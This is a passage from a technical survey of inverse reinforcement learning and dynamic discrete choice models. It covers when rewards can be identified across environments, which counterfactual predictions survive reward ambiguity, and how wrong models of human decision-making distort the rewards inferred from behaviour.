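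Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the single-environment limit to continuous states and actions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a similar theorem that goes beyond demonstrations, covering a learner with unlimited feedback in a single environment. The choice of environment also matters in the paper's example, where the reward is built from known features. Teaching in one of two environments produces a reward that works in both, while teaching only in the other leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

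### Why passing the rank test is not enough

These theorems assume that the analyst knows the choice frequencies exactly. The rank test is pass or fail, so two environments can pass it even if they differ only very slightly. Cao and colleagues had already warned that the equations can be so nearly redundant that small errors in the data cause large errors in the reward.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an extreme case. An *expert*, the usual IRL term for whoever is being observed, has two actions and moves between a bad state with reward 0 and a good state with reward 1, with β = 0.9. In one environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the other, this probability is 0.25, but taking one of the actions in the bad state raises it by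 a small amount δ.

The pair of environments passes the rank test for every δ above zero, but when δ is small, the expert's choices barely distinguish the true reward from its opposite, −1 for the good state. In the first environment, the expert's actions make no difference, so the expert chooses at random under either reward. In the second, with δ = 0.01, the expert in the bad state takes the action that is better under the true reward 50.2% of the time, while someone with the opposite reward takes it 49.8% of the time. It would take more than 100,000 recorded choices to tell them apart with 95% confidence.

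In the new environment the actions matter a great deal. The good state lasts for ever, and anyone in the bad state can choose at each step to stay there or to leave. An agent trained on the opposite reward chooses to stay about 96% of the time. Averaged over the two starting states, it loses about 4.81 of the 16.2 units that it could have collected, counting the entropy bonus. (The formula printed in the paper gives the choice to someone in the good state instead. That version produces a loss of only about 1.1, so the formula seems to contain a slip.)

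The example also shows that a large change in the environment can give the analyst no new information. Moving the probability of the bad state from 0.75 to 0.25 affects the expert greatly, but if the shift is the same for every state and action, the two laws have exactly the same shaping terms. In the example, these terms differ only because of the tiny δ.

How closely two environments together identify the true reward depends on the angle between their sets of shaping terms. Every possible reward function can be treated as a point in space. The rewards that fit the first environment then form a flat sheet through the true reward, and those that fit the second form another. Sampling error gives each sheet some thickness, and the learned reward can lie anywhere in the overlap. This overlap is a small region around the true reward (ignoring the harmless constant) if the sheets cross steeply,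 but it extends much further if they are almost parallel.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with *principal angles*, which extend the angle between two lines to spaces with more dimensions. The first principal angle is always zero, because both sheets contain the direction that adds a constant to every reward. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between the directions that remain. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

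ε̂ / [C sin²(θ₂/2)],

where C depends on the size of the rewards, the discount factor and how randomly the experts behave. When θ₂ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The formula shows which pairs of environments are informative, but it is little help in deciding how much data to collect. With logit behaviour, β = 0.9, two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the factor 1/C exceeds a trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants tend to be large, and note that these constants cover the worst case.

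In simulations, a larger angle predicted better transfer. Two experts crossed a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The learned reward was then tested in a south wind, and in still air with the meaning of the actions shuffled. When the experts' winds were stronger, the angle between their environments was larger and the learned reward did better in both tests.

The same paper proves that a reward learned in only one environment loses little under a transition law close enough to the original, provided the allowed rewards lie within a limited distance of one another.

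### Choosing which environments to observe

An analyst who can arrange the environments should pick those that reveal most about the reward. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) studied a maze with three goals and some squares of lava. In any fixed maze the expert goes to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. Their method keeps a range of plausible rewards and looks for the maze where the best single policy for all of them would be expected to fall furthest short of optimal. The expert then demonstrates the task in that maze, and the learner updates its estimate. After three rounds, the method had located all the goals and most of the lava.

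That method came without a guarantee about how many demonstrations it needs. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) gave such a guarantee for a related method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner can choose among a finite set of environments, each with finitely many states and actions. It knows which features the reward depends on and how random the expert's choices are, but has to learn the features' weights.

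The learner first takes the environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it picks the most informative environment, which is the one where the expert's best behaviour depends most strongly on the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the opening phase. Behaviour in an environment outside the set can incur a further loss that no amount of data removes, because it may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

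Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner saw 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss in the new environments, in hundredths of a unit of reward. In the "evenly diverse" sets, every environment differed markedly from the others. In the "unevenly diverse" sets, some environments were similar to each other and others were unlike the rest.

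| Method | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative environment from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Opening phase, then most informative | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

When the environments were evenly diverse, most of the improvement came from seeing several of them, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful selection mattered more when the environments were uneven. With only one environment, the learned reward did worse than a plain copy of the expert's policy.

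In a separate test with 100 mazes, choosing the most informative maze from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100, which is the fivefold reduction the paper reports. However, the guarantee covers the version with the opening phase, which caught up only after about 60 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues suggest that this phase is longer than necessary.

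The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes can be informative, because an expert who wanders evenly over the open squares shows that none of them has a higher reward than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule tends to avoid such mazes, because no policy can do much worse than the best one when no goal is reachable.

### Carrying a reward into a known target

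Often the analyst has demonstrations from only one environment and knows where the reward will be used. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of learning a reward from drivers on a test track and then using it to guide a car in city streets. Their data from the target environment record the outcome of each action but contain no expert behaviour.

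Hao and colleagues' *coupled minimax* method solves the equations for both environments together. The more obvious procedure is to estimate the reward from the first environment and then use it to compute a policy for the second, which carries any error in the first fit over into the second calculation. Solving the equations together cancels the effect of this error to a first approximation, but errors in the estimated transition laws remain.

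They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 episodes from the original environment and 25,000 from the target, the mean squared error in the estimated state values fell from 83.4 to 6.7. The treatment decisions hardly improved, and their shortfall from the best policy went from 0.171 to 0.168. An analyst who wants to know how well patients will do would gain much more from the method than one who only needs to choose treatments.

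The method relies on an anchor, here an assumed reward for giving no treatment, and is not a substitute for a second expert. With unlimited data it gives the same reward as the two-step procedure, so a wrong anchor causes the same error in both.

### Finding the same people with the same reward

Suitable variation is easy to create for a robot in a laboratory. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest moving objects or adding obstacles, and Villin and colleagues suggest changing the mass or friction of the objects the robot handles. One person can demonstrate the task under each condition within an afternoon. Driving is less convenient but still promising, because the same driver encounters different roads, cars and times of day.

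Most records of behaviour were not collected with this in mind, and comparing different groups of people is risky. Suppose the path is open in one town, where walking has a reward of −1, and closed in another, where people enjoy walking and its reward is 1. An analyst who assumes that both towns share the same rewards will conclude that walking has a reward of 1 in both and that boarding the train has a reward of 7.8 instead of 10. These rewards fit the behaviour in both towns exactly, so the analyst cannot detect the mistake from these data. When the path closes in the first town, the analyst will expect people to keep setting out on 73% of mornings, but they will set out on only 27%.

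Following the same people through a change avoids this problem, and Rolland and colleagues point out that economic environments change all the time. But the theorem requires people to have adapted to the new environment. A traveller who hasn't heard about the closure still sets out on 59% of mornings. An analyst who took this as a response to the closed path would infer that walking has a reward of about +0.4, meaning that the traveller enjoys it. This difficulty didn't arise in the experiments of Rolland, Schlaginhaufen, Villin and their colleagues, because each simulated expert was a policy computed for its own environment.

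If we wait for people to adapt to a new environment, their tastes may change too. A randomized trial can help by changing the environment for some people and not for others over the same period. Even then, the action has to involve the same behavior in both environments. Someone who turns back at a barrier halfway along the path has not taken the same walk as someone who reaches the station, so the −1 measured while the path is closed may not be the reward for the whole walk.

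## Theory: which predictions survive even when the reward is ambiguous

Even when the data don't identify the reward, an analyst can make a reliable prediction if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction. Economists then say that the counterfactual is identified.

Suppose the railway charges our traveller a fare worth 2 units of reward. Under the true reward, boarding is now worth 8 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so boarding beats waiting by 0.8. Under the misleading reward, which has a potential of 10 at the station, boarding is worth −2 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −2.8, so the margin is the same. At home, walking beats staying by 0.62 under both rewards. If the traveller follows the logit rule, both rewards predict setting out on 52% of mornings instead of 59%. Once the path closes, however, the two rewards predict opposite behaviour.

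The fare doesn't make the misleading reward's predictions wrong, because shaping a reward and then subtracting the fare gives the same result as subtracting the fare and then shaping. The misleading reward with the fare is therefore a shaped version of the true reward with the fare, so the two predict the same behaviour as long as the transition law is unchanged. Even the logarithm of the policy, which is useless as a reward once the path closes, correctly predicts the response to the fare.

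### A test for safe predictions

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derived a general condition. Most interventions that economists study change the reward from r to Hr + g, where the matrix H rescales or recombines the old rewards and g adds known amounts. The transition law may change as well. Write Dh for the old shaping term built from a potential h, and D̃h̃ for a shaping term in the new environment. The condition then amounts to this: for every h there must be some h̃ such that

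H D h = D̃ h̃.

The intervention must turn every harmless ambiguity in the old environment into a harmless ambiguity in the new one. The known payment g doesn't appear in this condition, so it can't affect the answer.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues write the condition with matrices that a computer can check. If the new reward of each action depends only on the old reward of the same action, it becomes

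H_a A_a = Ã_a H₀, with A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP₀)⁻¹,

for every action a other than a reference action 0. Here P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a, H_a is the part of H that applies to that action, and Ã_a is the same expression as A_a for the new environment. The formula involves only the intervention, the discount factor and the transition laws, so an analyst can run the check before estimating any reward.

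### Payments, percentages and closed paths

Predictions about the effect of adding a known payment to the reward, such as a tuition subsidy or a bonus for teachers who turn up to class, always survive the ambiguity. Aguirregabiria (2010) showed this for choices between two actions over a finite number of periods. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014) and Norets and Tang (2014) extended the result to an infinite horizon, and Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) to any number of actions. The analyst must be able to state the payment in units of reward without first resolving the ambiguity. For money, this requires an exchange rate between money and reward.

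Predictions based on percentage changes in reward usually fail. Suppose a smoother path makes walking to the station half as unpleasant. The true reward for walking rises from −1 to −0.5, and the traveller sets out on 61% of mornings instead of 59%. An analyst with the misleading reward, which is 8 for walking, halves it to 4 and predicts a fall to 41%. The prediction goes in the wrong direction because the analyst has halved the potential of the station along with the true reward for the walk.

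Only three changes to the reward are safe under every transition law: adding known payments, multiplying every reward by the same factor, and adding the same amount to every reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that any other change of the form Hr + g is safe only under some transition laws, so the analyst has to check the transition law.

Predictions generally do not survive a change in the transition law itself, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, and Norets and Tang, also showed. They survive a change in the discount factor only if that change meets the same restrictive condition.

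Removing an action is safe if the remaining actions lead where they did before. If the traveller could also cycle to work and the council banned cycling, the analyst could delete cycling from the list and recompute. Closing the path is different because the traveller can still set out but now ends up somewhere else. If a locked gate at the front door made it impossible to set out, the prediction would be safe. Removing an action can also remove states, as when the state records the last action taken. The transition law then has to change, and the answer depends on where the people who would have been in those states go instead.

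Predictions survive the addition of a new action only if its reward is a weighted combination of existing rewards, with weights that sum to one, plus a known amount, and its transition law combines the existing ones with the same weights. For example, a shuttle that takes one of two familiar routes, chosen by coin toss, would qualify, but a new railway generally would not.

Researchers sometimes ask how one group would behave with another group's rewards. Keane and Wolpin (2010), for example, gave minority women the preferences and circumstances of white women to study gaps in the labour market. If both groups face the same transition law, it is safe to swap the whole reward but not just part of it, such as the reward of one action, because each group's reward may contain a different potential.

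### When predicted behaviour is right but welfare is wrong

The fare lowers the value of being at the station from 10 to 8 under the true reward and from 0 to −2 under the misleading one. Both rewards give a loss of 2 at the station and 1.8 at home. The misleading value is too low by h(s) both before and after the fare, so the error cancels.

This cancellation requires the new potential h̃ to equal the old h, which is a stricter condition than the one for behaviour. Suppose the traveller starts to care twice as much about everything, so all the rewards double and the potential at the station goes from 10 to 20. The two rewards still predict the same choices, but the value of being at the station rises by 10 under the true reward and stays at zero under the misleading one.

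When the change in value is safe, it is safe only for a person in a given state. Being at the station is worth 2 more than being at home under the true reward, but 8 less under the misleading reward. So if an intervention leaves more people at the station, the change in the population's average value remains ambiguous.

| Intervention | Predicted behaviour | Change in value, in a given state |
|---|---|---|
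| Known payment | Safe | Safe |
| Every reward multiplied by the same factor | Safe | Not safe |
| One action's reward changed by a percentage | Generally not safe | Generally not safe |
| Action removed, other consequences unchanged | Safe | Safe |
| Action added | Safe if a blend of old actions | Safe if a blend of old actions |
| New transition law or discount factor | Generally not safe | Generally not safe |

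### Entry subsidies and cropland

A firm deciding whether to enter a market faces an entry cost, a fixed cost in each later period and a scrap value when it leaves. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit*, showed that analysts cannot separate the three using the usual data. Analysts therefore often set one to zero.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give an example in which the true entry cost is 9, the scrap value is 10, the fixed cost is 5.5 and the discount factor β is 0.95. An analyst who sets the scrap value to zero infers that the firm earns 0.5 by entering. One who sets the fixed cost to zero infers an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. Both sets of estimates fit the firm's behaviour exactly, because each equals the true reward with potential-based shaping added. The potentials for being in the market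 are 10 and −110 respectively.

The government then subsidises entry, either by a flat 0.9 or by 10% of the entry cost. The two subsidies are equal at the true entry cost. The table shows the results for a firm outside the market when demand is low.

| | True costs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of entry, no subsidy | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance of entry, flat subsidy | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
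| Chance of entry, 10% subsidy | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| Gain in firm's value, flat subsidy | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gain in firm's value, 10% subsidy | 5.5 | −0.3 | 89.8 |

With the scrap value set to zero, the 10% subsidy shrinks an imaginary gain from entering and so acts as a tax.

The two analysts also agree if the transition law changes so that demand is equally likely to be high, medium or low next period, whatever it is now. Both correctly predict an 87% chance of entry. The firm can't influence demand, and the analysts know how its sales profits depend on demand. They also assume, correctly, that the unknown costs don't depend on demand. The remaining potential therefore depends only on whether the firm is in the market, so its shaping term doesn't involve the transition probabilities of demand. Many published studies of market volatility rely on assumptions of this kind, and their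 predictions are reliable only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

The same paper shows how much this can matter, using data on American farmers' decisions about whether to plant crops. One version of the model assumes that leaving land unplanted has no cost or benefit apart from observable returns. The other drops this assumption and uses land sale prices to measure value, which requires its own assumptions about the land market. Estimates from the second version reject the first one's restrictions. Both versions still predict the same long-run response to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57, because raising returns works like adding a known payment.

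The two versions predict opposite responses to a fertilizer tax. The tax raises the cost of replanting by a tenth of what farmers save by resting the land for a year. In the first version, resting the land raises the average cost of the next planting from $722 to $2,584 an acre. The saving is negative, so the tax acts as a subsidy and cropland expands. In the version that uses land prices, a year's rest lowers the cost slightly, from $1,229 to $1,119, and the tax reduces cropland.

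### Bounds when the answer is not unique

An analyst who can't get a single answer can still report the range of answers consistent with the data. In the closed-path example, staying at home and being at work are known to have a reward of 0. The reward for walking is −1 + 0.9h(station) and the reward for waiting is −0.1h(station). If the analyst assumes only that the traveller enjoys neither walking nor waiting, h(station) must lie between 0 and about 1.1. The reward for walking then lies between −1 and 0, and the traveller will set out on 27% to 50% of mornings after the closure. This range is wide, but all of it is below the old 59%.

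Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a general method in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. The method uses a computer to search over all the rewards that fit the behaviour and satisfy the analyst's assumptions, and finds the smallest and largest values of the quantity of interest. If that quantity is a single number that varies continuously with the reward, every value in between is also possible.

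In one of their examples, a 20% subsidy on entry costs reduces the long-run chance that a firm is in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because it encourages firms to leave and re-enter later. If the analyst assumes that sales profits are known, that staying out earns nothing and that costs aren't negative, the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 12.4 points. If the analyst also assumes that entering costs more than the first period's profit but pays off in the long run, and that profits rise with demand, the range narrows to between 3.4 and 12.4 points, so the subsidy must lower the chance that a firm is in the market. These assumptions also rule out a scrap value of zero, which is the usual simplifying assumption.

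They then returned to a 2007 study of export subsidies in Colombia by Das, Roberts and Tybout, using data on 64 knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. That study ranked subsidies to export revenue first, to fixed costs second and to entry costs last. The table gives the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy under increasingly strong assumptions.

| Subsidy | Costs not negative | Plus limits on entry costs and profits | Plus constant scrap value |
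|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The estimates reproduce the whole ranking only if a firm's scrap value doesn't vary with exchange rates or demand. If scrap values are lower for firms with high export revenue, an entry subsidy could do better, because weaker exporters would enter and leave the export market while stronger ones stayed. Sampling error also makes the ranking uncertain. Even under the strongest assumptions, the 90% confidence intervals for the fixed-cost subsidy (11.0 to 13.7) and the entry subsidy (5.0 to 13.6) overlap heavily.

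### Confidence intervals without an anchor

Some useful quantities can be calculated without bounds or an anchor action. In section 1's driving example, taking the motorway every day is worth 0.27 units more than tossing a weighted coin. Using the logarithm of the policy as the reward gives the same difference, with −0.31 for the motorway and −0.58 for the coin. An analyst can therefore tell how much better one policy is than the other without knowing the toll or the value of punctuality.

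Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that this comparison works for any two policies under the original transition law and discount factor. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

The analyst still has to estimate the observed policy and the transition law from limited data. Flexible machine-learning methods can estimate both, but their errors carry over into the estimated value and make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Van der Laan and colleagues calculate how the estimated value responds to small errors in each estimate and add a correction that removes this effect to a first approximation. If the original estimates are accurate enough, the remaining error is small and standard confidence intervals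 become valid. The method also covers cases where some actions are removed and people choose again from the rest.

When a quantity requires the reward itself, the analyst can assume a value for the reward's average in each state under some reference policy. Using an anchor action is the special case where that policy always takes one action. A confidence interval calculated this way reflects sampling error but not the risk that the assumed average is wrong.

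### When rivals are part of the environment

If the government gives two rival firms a flat entry subsidy, each firm's reward changes by a known amount. Each firm's environment also changes, because its rival responds to the subsidy and this alters the odds of facing a competitor. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, use a two-firm entry game to argue that predictions can fail with competing firms even when they would be valid for a single decision-maker under the same intervention. An analyst who holds the rival's behaviour fixed can still use the single-agent test, but only to predict one firm's best response.

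Competition also hides part of the reward from an observer. Suppose a shop earns 10 a week when its competitor is closed and 2 when its competitor is open, and must decide whether to open without knowing whether the competitor will. If the competitor opens half the time, the shop expects to earn 6 by opening, so it makes the same choices as a shop that earns 6 whether or not the competitor opens. If the competitor goes out of business, the first shop's earnings rise to 10 while the second's stay at 6.

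Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that this problem is separate from potential shaping and needs a different kind of data. Observing the shop under new transition laws helps with shaping, but reveals nothing about earnings that average out over the competitor's behaviour. For that, the analyst needs to see the competitor follow different policies. With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, an unrestricted reward requires at least two transition laws and at least

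(MB − 1)/(M − 1)

rival policies, rounded up. With two states and one rival who is either in or out, that means three policies. A second rival raises the number to seven. If each extra rival has the same effect on profit, whichever rival it is, three policies are enough again, and a single transition law can suffice.

Observing enough policies doesn't guarantee a usable estimate if the policies barely differ, and the same is true of transition laws. For example, a rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 has technically followed three policies. Liu and Lin show that if the policies are ten times closer together, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival. Measuring an effect that occurs only when two rivals are both present takes about 10,000 times as much, because both rivals' behaviour has to vary.

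They checked what this means for airlines, using 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 routes served by both American and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of those observations, so its behaviour offered little variation to learn from. Without restrictions on how American's reward depended on Southwest, the data gave only 42 independent constraints on 48 unknown payoffs. Even the most precisely measured effect of Southwest's presence had an interval 52.7 logit units wide, where one unit is the gap that gives our driver's 73:27 split. The log-odds of the airline's observed choices varied by only 8.9 units, and narrowing the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much equally informative data.

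## Theory: when the model of the decision-maker is wrong

The results so far assume that the analyst knows how people turn rewards into choices, and that people know the odds they face. If either assumption is wrong, the analyst can infer the wrong reward even with unlimited data and a correct anchor action.

### A mistaken belief or an unusual taste

The driver from section 1 pays a toll worth 1 unit to use the motorway and gains 4 by arriving on time. The motorway is punctual with probability 0.9 and the side roads with probability 0.4. Suppose the driver now takes the motorway on only 27% of mornings. The motorway's Q must then be 0.6, which is 1 lower than the side roads' Q of 1.6.

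The driver may wrongly think that the motorway is no more punctual than the side roads, which gives the motorway a Q of −1 + 0.4 × 4 = 0.6. Or the driver may know the odds but dislike motorways by 2 units, which gives the same Q, −3 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.6. The table shows how often each driver would take the motorway after various changes.

| Change | Driver with the mistaken belief | Driver who dislikes motorways |
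|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% |
| The city abolishes the toll | 50% | 50% |
| The driver learns the true odds | 73% | 27% |
| Roadworks cut the motorway's odds to 0.5, and signs say so | 35% | 7% |

Abolishing the toll acts like a known payment, so we can't use it to distinguish the two drivers, but we can use the roadworks. The mistaken driver uses the motorway *more* after it gets worse, because the announced 0.5 is better than the 0.4 the driver had assumed. A navigation system that knows the true odds should originally have sent the first driver by motorway and the second by side roads.

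The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. One way to find out which explanation is right is to tell the person the facts and see what they do next.

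### Whether simplicity can separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in its most general form. They model a person as a reward and a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

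Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Our driver, for example, might care only about scenery and be very bad at pursuing it.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a preference for simplicity would help, measuring the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. They found three very simple pairs that explain any policy:

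- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The signs are reversed, so the person's actual choices have a reward of −1, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these pairs takes hardly more to describe than the policy itself. No other pair can be much simpler, since running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a sensible account of a person to take longer to write down, because it has to distinguish mistakes, such as forgetting a password, from preferences, such as paying extra for a quiet hotel room.

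This last step is weaker than the rest. The shortest program that generates human behaviour might work through something like wants and plans, in which case the sensible account would be among the simplest too, even if it were long. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

Reversing both the reward and the planner causes trouble even if that step fails. In the logit rule, replacing r with −r and σ with −σ changes the sign of every Q and V, so Q/σ and the policy stay the same. A driver who hates punctuality, enjoys paying tolls and tends to pick whatever they like least would therefore behave exactly like our original driver. The two descriptions are about equally complex, and they predict the same behavior under every transition law, so a second environment, which can resolve potential shaping, can't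 distinguish them.

Assuming that σ is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they prefer, would rule out this perverse driver. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* and argue that the analyst has to supply them from outside the behavioural data. One such assumption is not enough, because it leaves milder confusions, such as the one between the two drivers in the table. Without any assumptions, a machine acting for someone could do very badly, because whatever policy it follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

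Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so they must already share many normative assumptions. Researchers can assume particular biases or a planner close to the logit rule, or they can learn the planner from tasks where they know the reward. The last approach assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in those tasks as elsewhere. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

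### Which errors are tolerable

If no model of human choice will ever be exactly right, it matters how wrong a model can be and still be useful. Skalse and Abate answer this for the three standard models in the same 2023 paper as the transfer results in section 2. Suppose people choose by one rule and the analyst assumes another. They call the analyst's model *robust* to this error if the inferred reward is always close enough to the true one. "Close enough" means either that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, by a second standard, that they rank all policies in the same order.

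| Analyst's model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any rule that sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong σ |
| Maximum entropy | Rules that meet a more technical condition | A wrong σ |

An analyst using the Boltzmann model can identify the best option despite a surprisingly wide range of errors about the decision-maker, but even these tolerable errors can matter once the environment changes. Suppose three roads are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a driver, who takes the best one on 80% of mornings and each of the others on 10%. The Boltzmann model is wrong about this driver, since it implies that the second road should be more popular than the third. The analyst correctly infers that the first road is best, but values it above each of the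 others by the same amount, log 8, or about 2.1. If the best road closes, the analyst has no reason to recommend the road worth 2 over the road worth 0.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition law. Skalse and Abate prove this for a much wider class of models too. No model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged is robust to a wrong discount factor, unless actions never affect the next state. The causes are the same as in section 2. A shaping term built with one discount factor doesn't cancel under another, and reward moved between possible next states averages out only under the original transition law.

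These results classify errors as tolerable or intolerable but don't measure their size, so using 0.91 instead of 0.90 fails just as using 0.50 does. As with the results on transfer, a small error is less worrying when only moderate rewards are plausible.

Steinhardt and Evans use a simulation to show the effect of a wrong model of discounting. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1 unit, and the analyst wants to know how much she values finishing. She puts it off until the last day. Someone who discounts at a constant rate would do the task on the first day or not at all, apart from random lapses. After six days of waiting, an algorithm that assumes constant-rate discounting infers with very high confidence that Alice values finishing at less than 1 unit. When she finishes after all, the algorithm attributes all her behavior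 to noise, and its estimate returns almost to where it started.

A second algorithm allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a short delay matters much more if it starts now than if it starts later. Someone who discounts this way can prefer, every day, to start a task tomorrow. This algorithm never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring.

### Good predictions from the wrong motive

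Steinhardt and Evans warn that checking a model's predictions may not reveal that the model is wrong when people have long plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that concludes the person enjoys boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A more accurate model, in which the person works for the sake of the goal, could easily score below 99% if it gets a few details wrong. Choosing the model with the higher score would then mean choosing the wrong motive. If the goal were cancelled on day 50, that model would predict that the person carries on working.

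A more detailed record might reveal the motive, since people who study for an exam probably study differently from people who study for fun. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but doubt that it will always be enough, because simple models that ignore the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted better than models that include it. They suggest giving more weight to the predictions that depend most on the reward, which here would be those about day 100.

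The data can also fail to show a person's plan. Internet companies have many short records of different people, and even their long records mainly cover online activity. A long record might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the job that followed.

Analysts can also be wrong about what people are able to do. An algorithm that wrongly assumes someone could have taken an action may infer that they strongly prefer to avoid it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) in which mistakes about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward.

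### Rational expectations

Econometricians usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the probabilities people believe match the true ones. The analyst can then estimate the transition law from records of what happened and assume that people based their choices on it. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong identifying assumption. When it fails, the analyst's model of behaviour contains the wrong transition law, which is one of the errors Skalse and Abate found intolerable.

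Some newer IRL methods, called *model-free*, work directly from recorded steps (a state, an action and the next state) without estimating a transition law. This is convenient when nobody knows how to write the law down, as with a reader's beliefs about the next chapter of a serial. But Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also assume rational expectations, though less visibly.

Suppose the records cover 1,000 motorway mornings, and the driver was on time on 900 of them. A model-free algorithm estimates the motorway's value to the driver by averaging over these outcomes, so it takes the 0.9 chance of arriving on time into account without computing it explicitly. The calculation doesn't use the driver's mistaken estimate of 0.4. The algorithm will therefore attribute the driver's avoidance of the motorway to a dislike worth 2 units, just as a model-based method with the true odds would.

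### Tennis, where the reward is known

An analyst who knows the reward can reverse this reasoning and infer beliefs from choices. Professional tennis is a good place to try this, since it is reasonable to assume that a server cares only about winning the game. The players are also experienced and have a lot of money at stake, so if rational expectations hold anywhere, they should hold here.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies how top male players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. The reward is 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it. The state includes the score, whether it is a first or second serve, and the directions of recent serves. For each direction, the data show how often the serve lands in and how often the server then wins the rally.

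If servers and receivers were playing the best possible strategies against each other, every serve direction would give the server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server should use the better direction more. Anderson and colleagues rejected this equality for most pairs of players. They then calculated the best serve in every state, holding the receiver's behaviour fixed. With these serves, Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%, and Djokovic's against Nadal from 83% to 93.7%. Small improvements on each point add up over a game. If points are independent, raising the chance of winning each one from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

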